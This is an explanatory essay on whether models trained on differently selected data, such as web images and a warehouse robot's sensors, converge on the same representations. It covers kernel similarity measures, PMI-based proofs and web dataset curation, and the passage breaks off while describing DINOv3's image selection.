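# Selection in web training data, the representations models learn from it, and whether a robot with other senses would learn the same ones

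## The question, the two answers and how similarity is measured

Machine-learning models turn every photograph, sentence or sound they process into a list of numbers. Models from different groups, with different training data, often organize these lists in partly similar ways. If two items have similar lists in one model, they tend to have similar lists in another. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and therefore about whether it would still happen in a machine whose data are very different from web data.

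Suppose a developer trains one system on captioned photographs from the web. Someone chose to take each photograph, someone wrote the caption, and someone left both online. A logistics firm trains another system, a warehouse robot, on touch readings from its gripper, depth measurements, the forces in its joints, and video from a camera that runs all day without anyone framing a shot. Cups and bowls turn up in both sets of data. In the web data they appear in kitchen scenes, recipes and shop listings, while the robot's sensors register their rims, their weight and their tendency to slip. Would both systems represent a cup as similar to a bowl?

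According to the structure view, a robot with other senses would learn the same representations as today's models, because the world behind both sets of data has one structure and any capable learner has to find it. The selection view holds that today's models agree largely because people selected their data in similar ways, so a robot with other data could well learn different representations. The answer matters commercially as well as theoretically. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every kind of data leads to the same representations, a developer might as well use the most convenient kind, which is text, and that supporters of text-only training already draw this conclusion.

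### Representations, kernels and shared neighbours

A representation, in the engineering sense used here, is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to an input. Researchers usually take it from one layer of the network, where each number records how strongly one artificial neuron responds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns that discussions of convergence between models sometimes shift from this sense to the philosophers' sense of a mental representation, which implies a good deal that nobody has measured.

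Comparing two models number by number makes no sense. The seventeenth number in the web model has nothing to do with the seventeenth in the robot, and the lists may not even have the same length. What researchers can compare is which inputs each model treats as alike. For this they use the kernel, the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs as one model represents them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the paper that started the present debate, define each entry as an inner product,

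$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

where f(x) is the representation of input x. To get the entry, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products; for lists of equal overall size, the result is larger the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Comparing two models then means comparing two kernels, or, as the researcher Ilia Sucholutsky put it in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), "measuring the similarity of similarities".

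The two models can take different kinds of input, as long as someone can pair the inputs. For an image model and a language model, the pairs are photographs and their captions. To compare the web model with the robot, someone would have to photograph a set of objects and let the robot handle the same ones.

The main measure in the debate is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. An input's nearest neighbours in a model are the k inputs that the model represents as most similar to it. The score is the share of these k neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all inputs, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

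Here is a case small enough to do by hand, with invented numbers, five objects and k = 2. In the web model's kernel, the cup has a similarity of 0.8 with the bowl, 0.7 with the plate, 0.4 with the apple and 0.1 with the ball, so its two nearest neighbours are the bowl and the plate. In the robot's kernel the cup has 0.7 with the bowl, 0.6 with the apple (both fill a closed gripper), 0.5 with the ball and only 0.3 with the flat plate, so its neighbours are the bowl and the apple. The lists share one object out of two. The other four objects work the same way:

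| Object | Two nearest in the web model | Two nearest in the robot | In common | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup | bowl, plate | bowl, apple | bowl | 1/2 |
| Bowl | plate, cup | cup, plate | cup, plate | 1 |
| Plate | bowl, cup | bowl, cup | bowl, cup | 1 |
| Apple | bowl, plate | ball, cup | none | 0 |
| Ball | apple, bowl | apple, cup | apple | 1/2 |

The shares add up to 3, and 3 divided by 5 objects gives a score of 0.6.

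A score of 0.6 is only slightly higher than chance would produce here. If the robot's lists were unrelated to the web model's, each of the other n − 1 objects would have a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the robot's list for the cup, so on average that share of the web model's list would reappear by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that k/(n − 1) is the expected score for unrelated representations. With five objects and k = 2, it is 2/4, or 0.5. Koepke and colleagues correct for chance by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by the largest possible gap, which here turns 0.6 into 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Both invented systems place the cup next to the bowl, but overall they agree little more than two random arrangements would, so the opening question about one pair of objects is a useful illustration but a poor test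 of overall agreement.

Real comparisons use far more inputs, so the score expected by chance is close to zero. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 photograph–caption pairs and k = 10, which gives a chance score of 10/1,023, just under 0.01, compared with the 0.16 that their image and language models reached.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two kernels across every pair of items. It subtracts averages from each table, multiplies the tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and rescales the sum so that 0 means no alignment and 1 means the same table up to scale. The comparison includes unrelated pairs, such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose similarity Huh and colleagues suggest may not be worth getting exactly right.

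### Coarse, local and global agreement

Two models can agree in at least three senses. They agree coarsely if they sort inputs into the same broad categories, such as crockery and tools. They agree locally if each input has the same close neighbours in both models, and globally if every distance between inputs in one model matches the corresponding distance in the other.

Two models with identical distances must have identical neighbours, and models with identical neighbours must have identical clusters, but the reverse is not guaranteed. For example, squaring every entry in the web model's kernel changes the cup's similarities to 0.64, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01. Their order is unchanged, so every neighbour list is unchanged and the mutual nearest-neighbour score between the old and new tables is 1, although the geometry is different and CKA can fall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation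 Hypothesis?* (2026) centres on this distinction. It separates which items are near each other from how far apart they are, and checks each both within small neighbourhoods and across the whole collection.

The neighbour score measures finer agreement when the collection is larger. Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with cars. A small collection may contain only one other car, so an image model and a language model will both return it. In a larger collection, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both neighbours are sensible, but they no longer match. The score therefore mostly measures coarse agreement when it uses ten neighbours out of about a thousand inputs, and much finer agreement when it uses ten out of a million.

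Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank criteria of agreement from weak to strong and argue that recent studies reach conflicting conclusions about the same models because they apply criteria of different strength. The robot might divide objects into containers, tools and packaging as the web model does, but place a cup next to a tin of the same diameter, while the web model places it next to a saucer. Anyone who claims that the robot "would learn the same representation" therefore has to specify how strong a criterion of agreement they mean.

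### The structure view

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the best-known form of the structure view. Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (types of data, such as images, text, sound, touch or movement) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In the paper, Z stands for the real world outside the cave. A camera produces an image X of an event in Z, and a writer produces a sentence Y about the same event. A model trained only on images and a model trained only on sentences are therefore both learning about Z.

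Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world." In *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, a profile by his department, MIT EECS, he included sound as another shadow and described what lies behind them as "some kind of causal reality".

Models that learn from the same world could still represent it differently, since there might be many good ways to do so. Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that narrow the options. First, every extra task a model has to perform rules out some representations. Second, a larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions among those that fit the data, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with network size.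 They also argue mathematically that, in an idealised world, certain learners end up with similarities equal to pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance.

By this reasoning, a warehouse robot that has to predict what happens when it tilts, stacks or drops cups and bowls needs to register, with whatever sensors it has, that both hold liquid, have an open top and spill when tilted. The same spill can appear in a photograph and as a sudden drop in the load on a wrist joint.

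The hypothesis combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that strong models resemble each other, which Huh and colleagues call the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. The second is that what strong models have in common reflects reality. Someone who holds the selection view can readily accept the resemblance but disagrees about where it comes from.

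### The selection view

Selection bias is the difference between what happens in the world and what gets into a dataset, caused by how people chose the items. In web data it begins with the design of ordinary cameras, which engineers build to record the light that human eyes can see. People then choose what to photograph. A cup is usually in a cupboard, but people mostly photograph it on a laid table, beside a saucer, from about the height of a seated person's head. They write about cups in much the same situations, and websites keep what visitors want to see. In curation, the deliberate part of selection, developers then filter the collected data, remove duplicates and balance the remainder.

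An image model and a language model trained on web data will both represent cups as similar to saucers. Their agreement is real and may be useful, but it requires only that the same sort of people, with the same interests, produced both datasets, not any deep fact about cups. More data from the same source would strengthen the agreement, but it would remain just as specific to those people's interests.

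Published critics have made parts of this case. *Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence and the use of kernels to measure it, but objects to the Platonic conclusion. It argues that the endpoint in the hypothesis's own mathematics is a statistic about what occurs together in the distribution that generates the data. For web models, people's choices help shape that distribution. Koepke and colleagues would expect overlapping internet data to produce the broad category-level match between image and language models.

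Quanta Magazine explains that if several models learn from the same dataset and the stronger ones resemble each other more, they may simply have become better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Resemblance between models trained on different datasets would be more convincing, and resemblance between models trained on different types of data more convincing still. This ordering is reasonable, but it assumes that different types of data come from independent sources. A caption written for a photograph depends heavily on the photograph.

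Huh and colleagues concede that sociological bias could also push models towards human-like representations, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers often set out, openly or not, to build systems that reason and perform as humans do. Available hardware favours some designs over others, which pushes in the same direction. These pressures affect which models people build, whereas the selection view is about the data people train them on. Both would produce agreement that comes partly from people's choices and not only from the world.

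Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley and a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, has criticized the hypothesis paper's test. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions it used contained very similar information by design, whereas much of what people meet in the world is hard to translate, which is why people visit a museum instead of reading its catalogue. His objection resembles the selection view but is separate from it, because the selection view is about training data and holds that photographers' habits shape what models learn. Even a perfect test would not address that concern, and Efros's objection would still apply if the models had learned from cameras pointing in random directions.

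The selection view also has a weakness, because the physical world shapes what people choose to record. They photograph cups on tables partly because gravity keeps cups on tables, and they write about cups and bowls together partly because both hold soup. Some of what looks like a shared human habit is therefore an indirect effect of physical structure, so finding selection in the data does not by itself show that the structure view is wrong. The two views make different predictions only for a learner whose data did not go through that selection.

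### Other events and other senses

The warehouse robot is such a learner, but it differs from the web model in two ways. It encounters different things (a difference of distribution), such as cartons, pallets and failed grasps, but no birthday cakes. It also senses events differently (a difference of modality).

An experimenter could in principle vary the events and the sense separately. Training an ordinary image model on footage from an ordinary camera on the warehouse ceiling would change the events but not the sense. To change the sense instead, the experimenter could record data from a touch-sensing glove worn by someone who handles exactly the objects that appear in web photographs, in the same proportions.

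Models that learn through different senses can agree only to a limited extent, even if the structure view is correct. Huh and colleagues note that touch could convey the shapes in a scene but not its colours, and their mathematical argument strictly holds only for bijective observations, which lose no information. When observations do lose information, they suggest that two models will align only up to a limit set by how much information the two signals share and by each model's capacity. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each animal inhabits its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. The tick's world consists of gradients of warmth, and the bat's consists of echoes. Two such worlds may overlap only partly.

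A change in the events a robot encounters can alter its representations even if its senses miss nothing. If the robot meets cups only in boxes of twelve, it can sense them well and still have good reason to represent them as closer to cardboard than to bowls. The structure view predicts agreement here only if the important similarities survive a large change in how often things occur together. This is a stronger assumption than that photographs and sentences reflect the same world.

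Comparisons between image and language models mostly test the effect of changing the sense. When each caption describes its own photograph, the two models are compared on nearly the same events, and their training data come from the same human-centred sources. High agreement therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on the ceiling camera's footage would learn similar representations. A low score for the robot would also be hard to interpret, because either its different senses or the different events in its data could have caused it.

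Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems that must perform well on many tasks, which would exclude many warehouse robots. A narrow task may allow shortcuts that have little to do with reality, so a robot that only moves cartons could represent cups and bowls very differently from other models without contradicting the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues add that robotics does not yet have a standard way of representing states of the world, which they blame partly on expensive, slow hardware that limits the quantity and variety of training data.

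## What theory predicts when two learners see different data

The most explicit reason to expect the warehouse robot and the web model to agree is a short proof by Huh and colleagues that learners with different senses end up with the same kernel. The proof assumes that both learners encounter the same events with the same frequencies. This assumption can hardly fail in the proof's idealised setting, where there is only one stream of events to observe, but the robot and the web model observe different streams.

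### From events to one kernel

In the proof, the world is a sequence of separate events, such as a dog running past or a door closing. Learners have access to these events only through an observation function, which turns each event into a reading, such as an array of pixels, a sound, a force or a word. The function is bijective, so each event gives exactly one reading and each reading identifies exactly one event.

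Some events tend to happen close together in time. Let P(a, b) be the probability that events a and b fall within the same short window, and P(a) the overall frequency of a. The learner receives pairs of readings. Some pairs come from one window, others from two independent draws across the whole sequence, and the learner has to tell the two kinds apart using only the inner product of its vectors for the two readings. This is contrastive learning. The ideal score for a pair is the log of the odds that it came from one window, and Bayes' rule turns this into

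$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where c depends only on the mix of the two kinds of pairs in training. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. A learner that does the task perfectly has a kernel equal to PMI, apart from the constant.

If a second learner has another sense that only gives the events different names, two of its readings occur together exactly as often as the first learner's two corresponding readings. PMI depends only on these frequencies, so both learners have the same kernel, as does any other learner whose sense loses no information.

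Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and took vectors for 20 colour words from two language models. The colour arrangements from the photographs and from both language models roughly matched a standard map of human colour perception. Photographers influenced these data too, but neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so this is a plausible example of structure that would remain if different photographers had taken the pictures.

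### When a dataset keeps some pairs more often than others

Huh and colleagues do not consider selected data, but their formula makes the effect easy to derive. Suppose a dataset keeps each co-occurring pair (a, b) with probability s(a, b). Let s̄(a) be the average rate at which it keeps pairs containing a, and S the average rate over all pairs. The new probability of the pair is s(a, b)P(a, b)/S and the new frequency of a is s̄(a)P(a)/S. Putting these into the definition of PMI gives

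$$\mathrm{PMI}'(a,b) = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + \log s(a,b) - \log \bar s(a) - \log \bar s(b) + \log S.$$

If the dataset keeps every pair at the same rate, the extra terms add up to zero and the kernel stays as it was. Otherwise it changes, and the important question is whether the change concerns single events or their combination. The odds ratio separates the two. For events a and a′ on one side and b and b′ on the other,

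$$\log \mathrm{OR} = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + \mathrm{PMI}(a',b') - \mathrm{PMI}(a,b') - \mathrm{PMI}(a',b).$$

Any term that depends on one event alone cancels, because it appears here once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The selection then contributes only the log of s(a, b)s(a′, b′) / s(a, b′)s(a′, b). If s is the product of a rate for a and a rate for b, this fraction is 1 and the odds ratio is unchanged. Otherwise, the selection becomes part of the kernel.

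Suppose 100 scenes each show one animal on one surface: 20 have a dog on grass, 30 a dog on a floor, 10 a cat on grass and 40 a cat on a floor. The odds ratio is (20 × 40)/(30 × 10), or 2.67. One collector is three times as likely to keep a grass scene as a floor scene, so the counts become proportional to 60, 30, 30 and 40. Another is three times as likely to keep a scene of a dog on grass as any other scene, which gives 60, 30, 10 and 40. The table shows how often each combination occurs relative to chance (PMI is the logarithm of these figures).

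| Combination | All scenes | Grass scenes tripled | Only dog-on-grass tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog, grass | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| Dog, floor | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Cat, grass | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Cat, floor | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8.00 |

The first collector changes all four entries but leaves the odds ratio at 2.67, while the second triples it. The entry for dogs on grass, the second collector's favourite pair, is the same in the last column as in the first because dogs and grass have both become more common overall. The preference shows up in the other three combinations, so anyone who checked only dogs on grass would miss it.

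The logarithm of the odds ratio is the inner product of two displacements between vectors, one from cat to dog and the other from floor to grass. This product rises from 0.98 to 2.08 in the second collector's data, so the difference between a dog and a cat lies much more in the direction from floor to grass.

A selection that factorises can still change nearest neighbours. Suppose there are 100 dog scenes (40 on grass, 55 on floors, 5 on snow) and 100 fox scenes (30 on grass, 5 on floors, 65 on snow). Grass is closer to dogs than to foxes, since 40% of dog scenes have grass and only 30% of fox scenes do. If selection triples the number of floor scenes, grass falls to 40 of 210 dog scenes (19%) and 30 of 110 fox scenes (27%), so it is now closer to foxes. Every odds ratio is unchanged, but a score based on nearest neighbours would fall.

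If the web model and the robot learn from the same world through different selections, their log odds ratios differ by whatever part of the selections does not factorise and is not common to both. If the selections are identical, the difference is zero, however unusual the selection. The proof also works with the photographers' frequencies in place of the world's, so it supports only the claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* distinguishes this modest reading from the metaphysical one.

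Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also accept that models share structure and doubt that this structure is Platonic. They suggest that it could come from the methods that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. The formula separates the last two. People's preferences enter through s, while conditions on Earth are already in P(a, b) and also affect the warehouse robot.

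According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), two representations can have the same structure on one distribution of inputs and differ elsewhere, so any claim of convergence applies only to the inputs compared. For example, two models whose representations match on web photographs may represent pallets differently.

### Pairs that nobody records

If nobody ever records a pair, s(a, b) is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, which cannot be the inner product of finite vectors. The proof's appendix excludes this case by assuming that PMI between different events stays within finite bounds. This assumption is part of a condition under which vectors can reproduce PMI exactly. Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and expect convergence even without it.

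If a dataset keeps some pairs at a tenth of the usual rate, someone who knows the rates can correct the counts, but this is impossible for pairs that are left out entirely. A cup floating in mid-air is missing from the photographs because it does not happen, and a cup in a closed, dark cupboard is missing because nobody takes the picture. How a model treats either case depends on the rest of its data and on how it generalises.

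Models can generalise surprisingly far. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, simple language models that give each word a single vector. These models learn the leading patterns in a table that is close to the PMI of all word pairs, so the link between PMI and representations holds for more than Huh and colleagues' idealised learner. In these models, the months of the year form a circle. The researchers removed every entry that paired two different months from a 25,000-word table for English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order.

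The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more often with "August", so many words carry information about the time of year. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues also prove why the circle is so robust. The strength of the seasonal pattern grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so in a large enough vocabulary the deletion makes no difference.

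This is the best theoretical support for the structure view on unrecorded pairs. When one variable in the world causes many co-occurrences, a learner can infer a missing one from the variable's other effects. A web model might represent a cup in a dark cupboard well because people have recorded so much about cups, shelves and kitchens.

However, the proof covers only a fixed number of missing entries. Suppose writers mention summer holidays constantly and hardly ever mention November. This habit depends on the time of year, so it changes the entry for every pair of seasonal words, and the disturbance grows with the vocabulary just as the pattern does. The proof doesn't guarantee that the circle survives in that case. A general preference for daylight or for tidy rooms seems closer to this kind of selection than to the deletion of a few pairs. Audits of real web datasets examine how their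 filters act.

### How far training fixes a representation

Two learners with identical data might still represent them differently. Identifiability results show which features of a representation are determined by the data and the training objective. Huh and colleagues cite Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) on contrastive learners and Roeder and colleagues (2021) on predictive ones to argue that practical methods also learn co-occurrence relations. This argument makes the PMI result less dependent on its idealised learner, but it does not mean that the data determine the kernel under every method.

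*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that training a language model on next-word prediction determines its vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can rotate the vectors, which preserves the distances between them, but it can also stretch them, which may not. Suppose a model puts "cup" at (0, 0), "bowl" at (1, 0) and "ball" at (0, 2), so that the bowl is nearer to the cup. A second model multiplies the first coordinate by three and divides the matching coordinate of its output vectors by three. Every predicted probability stays the same, but the bowl is now at (3, 0), so the ball is nearer to the cup. Two models can therefore make identical predictions, and do equally well at the task, but have different nearest neighbours for the same word.

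The main theorem in the same paper concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two related views, such as two captions of one photograph, while another term in the objective keeps it from giving every input the same vector. Balestriero and LeCun prove that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs link the same states of the world with the same probabilities. The theorem also requires lossless observations and a solution that is unique apart from rotation. The premise about matching probabilities is close to the one in the PMI proof, which also requires both learners to see the same things occur together.

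They then relax the premise a little. Let L₁ and L₂ be tables of how strongly each learner's training pairs link any two states of the world. After the best rotation, the typical distance between the two learners' vectors is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\,\lVert L_1 - L_2 \rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences, and δ is the gap in strength between the weakest pattern that the second learner's vectors have room for and the strongest that they leave out. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18% of the bound.

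A version of the argument for groups of patterns suggests that a group well separated in strength from the others is hard to disturb, while patterns near the cut-off need not align at all. If broad categories such as crockery and packaging produce the strong patterns, two learners with moderately different data would still agree on those categories but agree less on finer distinctions. But the bound assumes that both learners encounter each state equally often and differ only in how their training pairs link the states, so it does not cover the robot, which sees cartons all day and never a birthday cake.

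Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, found a more basic difficulty, which arises when the two views in a training pair always show exactly the same state. The learner has to give each state a consistent vector, but no pair connects one state with another, so the objective doesn't depend on how the states are arranged relative to each other. With 60 states and vectors of 8 numbers, the equally good solutions have 436 degrees of freedom, and rotations account for only 28 of them. Two perfectly trained learners can therefore differ as much as the method allows. Li's note is a single-author preprint written with an AI writing assistant, but its core argument is easy to check, because any function of the state gives two views of the same state identical vectors and so has zero prediction error.

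Balestriero and LeCun define their training pairs more generally, as views of states "that the world itself relates", and under that definition the theorem is still substantive. Li's objection shows that its substance has to come from the training pairs. Whether a model learns that a cup and a bowl are similar depends on pairs that connect cups with bowls, directly or through a chain. In common training methods, no one chooses these connections. Vision models often learn from two crops of one photograph, and language models from a text and its continuation, so different scenes are connected only when their fragments happen to overlap. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the connections then depend on how the data cover the world. A camera that runs all day could connect each moment with the next, which a collection of single photographs cannot do.

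The training method also affects which grade of agreement to expect. Shi and colleagues argue that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. They prove this in two simple cases, using a linear autoencoder for the procedure and a small contrastive model for the objective. The web model and the robot would probably differ in method as well as in data.

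Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give a more hopeful account of local agreement. In their model, a representation is a weighted sum of an object's attributes plus noise. The object has the same attributes for every learner, but the weights depend on the training data and the objective. They prove that if the weights stay within limits and the noise is small, objects that share enough attributes are close in every model, even where the overall distances differ. If selection changed only the weights, close neighbours would therefore mostly stay close.

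They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words, with noise that seems to fall with the square root of a word's frequency. A word a hundred times rarer would have ten times the noise. If the same holds across senses, the robot and the web model should agree best on objects that are common in both datasets, and we would learn little from a cup that the robot has gripped only twice. The weak point is that the model of Bangachev and colleagues assumes a common list of attributes, when the two views differ on whether a gripper's data lead to the same attributes as photographs do.

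### Senses that merge events

The analysis so far assumes that every sense is lossless, but a gripper registers a red cup and a blue cup as the same event. For the gripper, how often a cup occurs with something else, relative to chance, is the average of the figures for red and blue cups, weighted by how common each colour is among the cups. Selection can therefore affect the result in a second way, by changing how common each colour is in the data.

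Suppose there are 40 scenes with red cups, 40 with blue cups and 40 with plates. The red cups are on the table in 30 scenes and on the shelf in 10, the blue cups are on the table in 10 and on the shelf in 30, and the plates are split 20 and 20. For a camera, the odds ratio of table to shelf, compared with plates, is 3 for red cups and 1/3 for blue cups. A gripper that can't distinguish the colors has 40 cups on the table and 40 on the shelf, so its ratio is 1. Then suppose we keep all scenes with red cups three times as often. This selection depends on one event alone, and both of the camera's ratios stay the same. But the gripper now has 100 cups on the table and 60 on the shelf, so its ratio rises to 1.67. A selection that leaves the odds ratios of a lossless sense unchanged can change those of a sense that merges events, so the effects of different senses and different events are not simply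 additive.

Merging also limits how far two learners can agree. Huh and colleagues suggested such a limit, and Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of it. They use "nuisance" for anything particular to one modality, such as the wording of a caption or the viewpoint of a photograph. Suppose each learner represents a scene as a vector of k numbers, scaled to be uncorrelated and of equal variance. The state of the world explains some fraction of each learner's representation, and ρ is the lower of the two fractions. Even after the rotation that best aligns them, the average squared distance between the two learners' vectors for the same scene is at least 2k(1 − ρ). Capacity that one learner uses for its own nuisance can't contribute to agreement, whatever the other learner does.

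They tested this on Flickr photographs with five captions each, using k = 32, which makes the largest possible distance 64. A text model that had learned to match different captions of one photograph had a ρ of 0.804, which gives a minimum distance of 12.6 (from unrounded figures). Its measured distance to the vision model DINOv2 was 33.5. For a next-word model trained on the same captions, the minimum was 25.1 and the measured distance was 40.3. As predicted, the model with the lower minimum was closer to DINOv2, but much of the distance remains unexplained. As Li points out, the bound can only rule out agreement. Even when ρ is 1 and the minimum is zero, two learners can be as far apart as possible.

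Nuisance in this sense may be essential to the learner. Balestriero and LeCun note that a system that acts through a camera must track its viewpoint, although no caption determines it. A robot that devoted 8 of its 32 numbers to the position of its own arm would be at a distance of at least 16 from any text model, and it would perform worse without those 8 numbers.

For models trained jointly on images and captions, theory also predicts which information the learned representation keeps. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene by factors such as shape, size and colour. A caption may omit some of these factors and get others wrong. At the optimum, the factors that captions report faithfully can be recovered from the representation, and those they omit or misreport cannot. If captions never mention size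 and sometimes call a black cat red, for example, the representation depends on shape alone. The paper uses "selection bias" for the omission of factors from captions, whereas selection in the dog-and-cat example determines which scenes enter the data.

This result concerns a model that learns from both modalities together, so it does not show that models trained separately on gripper and camera data would converge. It does suggest that a model trained to match the two kinds of data would keep shape, which both senses register, and lose colour and probably temperature. High agreement after such training would result from the matching.

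### What a wide range of tasks adds

PMI is only one candidate for what models converge on, and some arguments for the structure view do not depend on it. Huh and colleagues argue that extra tasks rule out representations, and they connect this to what Cao and Yamins (2024) call the contravariance principle, which holds that harder goals have fewer solutions. If the robot and the web model both have to do so much that few representations remain possible, they should learn similar ones.

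This works only if some representation suits both sets of tasks, and for many tasks one does. A mug can hold liquid whether it appears in a kitchen photograph or on a warehouse shelf. But the answers to other tasks depend on how often things occur in the data. A learner trained on all 100 scenes should estimate an odds ratio of 2.67 for how much grass favours dogs over cats, and one trained on the second collector's data should estimate 8. Each estimate is correct for the data that learner saw. Knowing such frequencies helps a learner predict hidden words or missing parts of an image, and adding more tasks of this type would make the two learners differ more.

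Huh and colleagues assume that a model that fits a large dataset better also fits reality better, and their example of enough data is the entire internet plus all offline scientific measurements. The assumption would be safe for a dataset that somehow contained everything in its true proportions. But more data from the second collector only brings the estimate closer to 8.

Huh and colleagues extend their argument about network size to different training objectives, provided that these have similar optimal solutions. They give no reason why different data should have the same optimum. A larger model may even make the difference more visible, because it has room for weak patterns, and in Balestriero and LeCun's analysis, patterns near the cut-off are the most vulnerable to a mismatch in the data.

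Learners with enough capacity could solve the same tasks in many ways, so the argument that they converge also depends on a preference for simple solutions. Huh and colleagues add that the fundamental laws of nature may be simple too. However, how simple a solution is depends on the inputs. Renaming every event doesn't change PMI, but it can make a simple function complicated. A force sensor in the robot's wrist measures the weight of a cup almost directly, while a vision model has to infer it from material, size and apparent contents. The same preference for simplicity could therefore lead the robot to organize objects by weight and the web model to organize them by appearance, even if both signals contained all the information.

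Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which performs well under a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. These shifts include changes in how often events occur, so the agent cannot rely on an odds ratio of 2.67 or 8, which the next shift may change. It must have learned relationships that hold when the frequencies change, for instance that tilting a full cup spills it. Two agents that met this condition in the same environment would share causal knowledge even if they had trained on very different mixtures of events.

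A given system may not meet this condition, because training on one selected collection does not ensure good performance when the frequencies change. A robot that works in a single warehouse with fixed stock faces few shifts, while one that works in many buildings and handles new products faces far more, so by this argument the second robot is more likely to agree with the other learner. The shifts must also concern things that both agents can sense and need to know about. Even then, the theorem only covers what an agent knows, and the stretched vectors of the two next-word models show that two learners can know the same things and still have different neighbours in their representations. A robot that had learned what causes spills would treat cups and bowls alike when it tilted them, but it might still represent a cup as closer to a tin of the same diameter than to a bowl.

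## What selection leaves in web image and text datasets

A web dataset leaves out nearly everything that happens. Developers filter out some of it, but people make most of the choices much earlier, when they choose what to photograph. These choices change the odds ratios between events if people prefer particular combinations of events, but not if they only prefer single events.

### From a kitchen to a training set

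Suppose a family owns six cups. One is on the table next to a plate of pancakes, two are in the sink with dirty pans, and three are in a cupboard. Someone photographs the pancakes, and the cup next to them is in the picture. This choice of subject favours the combination of a cup and food over the combination of a cup and dirty pans.

Photographers shape a picture before they take it, for example by keeping the sink out of the frame, turning a cup so that its handle shows, or waiting until everybody looks up. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, use the term capture bias for the effects of positioning, lighting, background and camera settings. They also note that people pose when they know about the camera, so a model trained on posed pictures may do badly on people who are unaware of it. Photographers then choose which pictures to put online,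 perhaps one shot out of eight. People who contribute pictures can differ from everyone else in where they live and how well off they are, and each platform has its own mix of subjects.

The caption, "Sunday pancakes", doesn't mention the cup. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) points out that people give similar images different names and very different images the same name, so even a caption that named the cup would be an unreliable label. If the page is public, a crawler (a program that follows links and copies what it finds) can now collect the picture in whatever size the website stores it.

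LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million images with the text that accompanied them on web pages. Its builders scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image and a text match, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3 (Shirali and Hardt, 2023, *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*). A photograph of pancakes captioned "Sunday pancakes" would probably pass, but the same photograph captioned "Best morning ever" probably wouldn't. Captions in such a collection therefore mostly describe their images, partly because the filter removed many that didn't.

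Deduplication keeps only one copy of a picture that ten thousand people have reposted, which lowers the weight of whatever people like to share. Balancing goes further by reducing the number of pictures of common kinds.

### How DINOv3's developers chose one image in ten

DINOv3 is a vision model from Meta that learns from images without captions or labels. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which the platform's moderators had already screened. They used the older model DINOv2 to turn each image into a vector, then grouped similar vectors into clusters at five levels, from 200 million small clusters averaging about 85 images each to 25,000 large ones. Sampling evenly across this hierarchy left 1.689 billion images.

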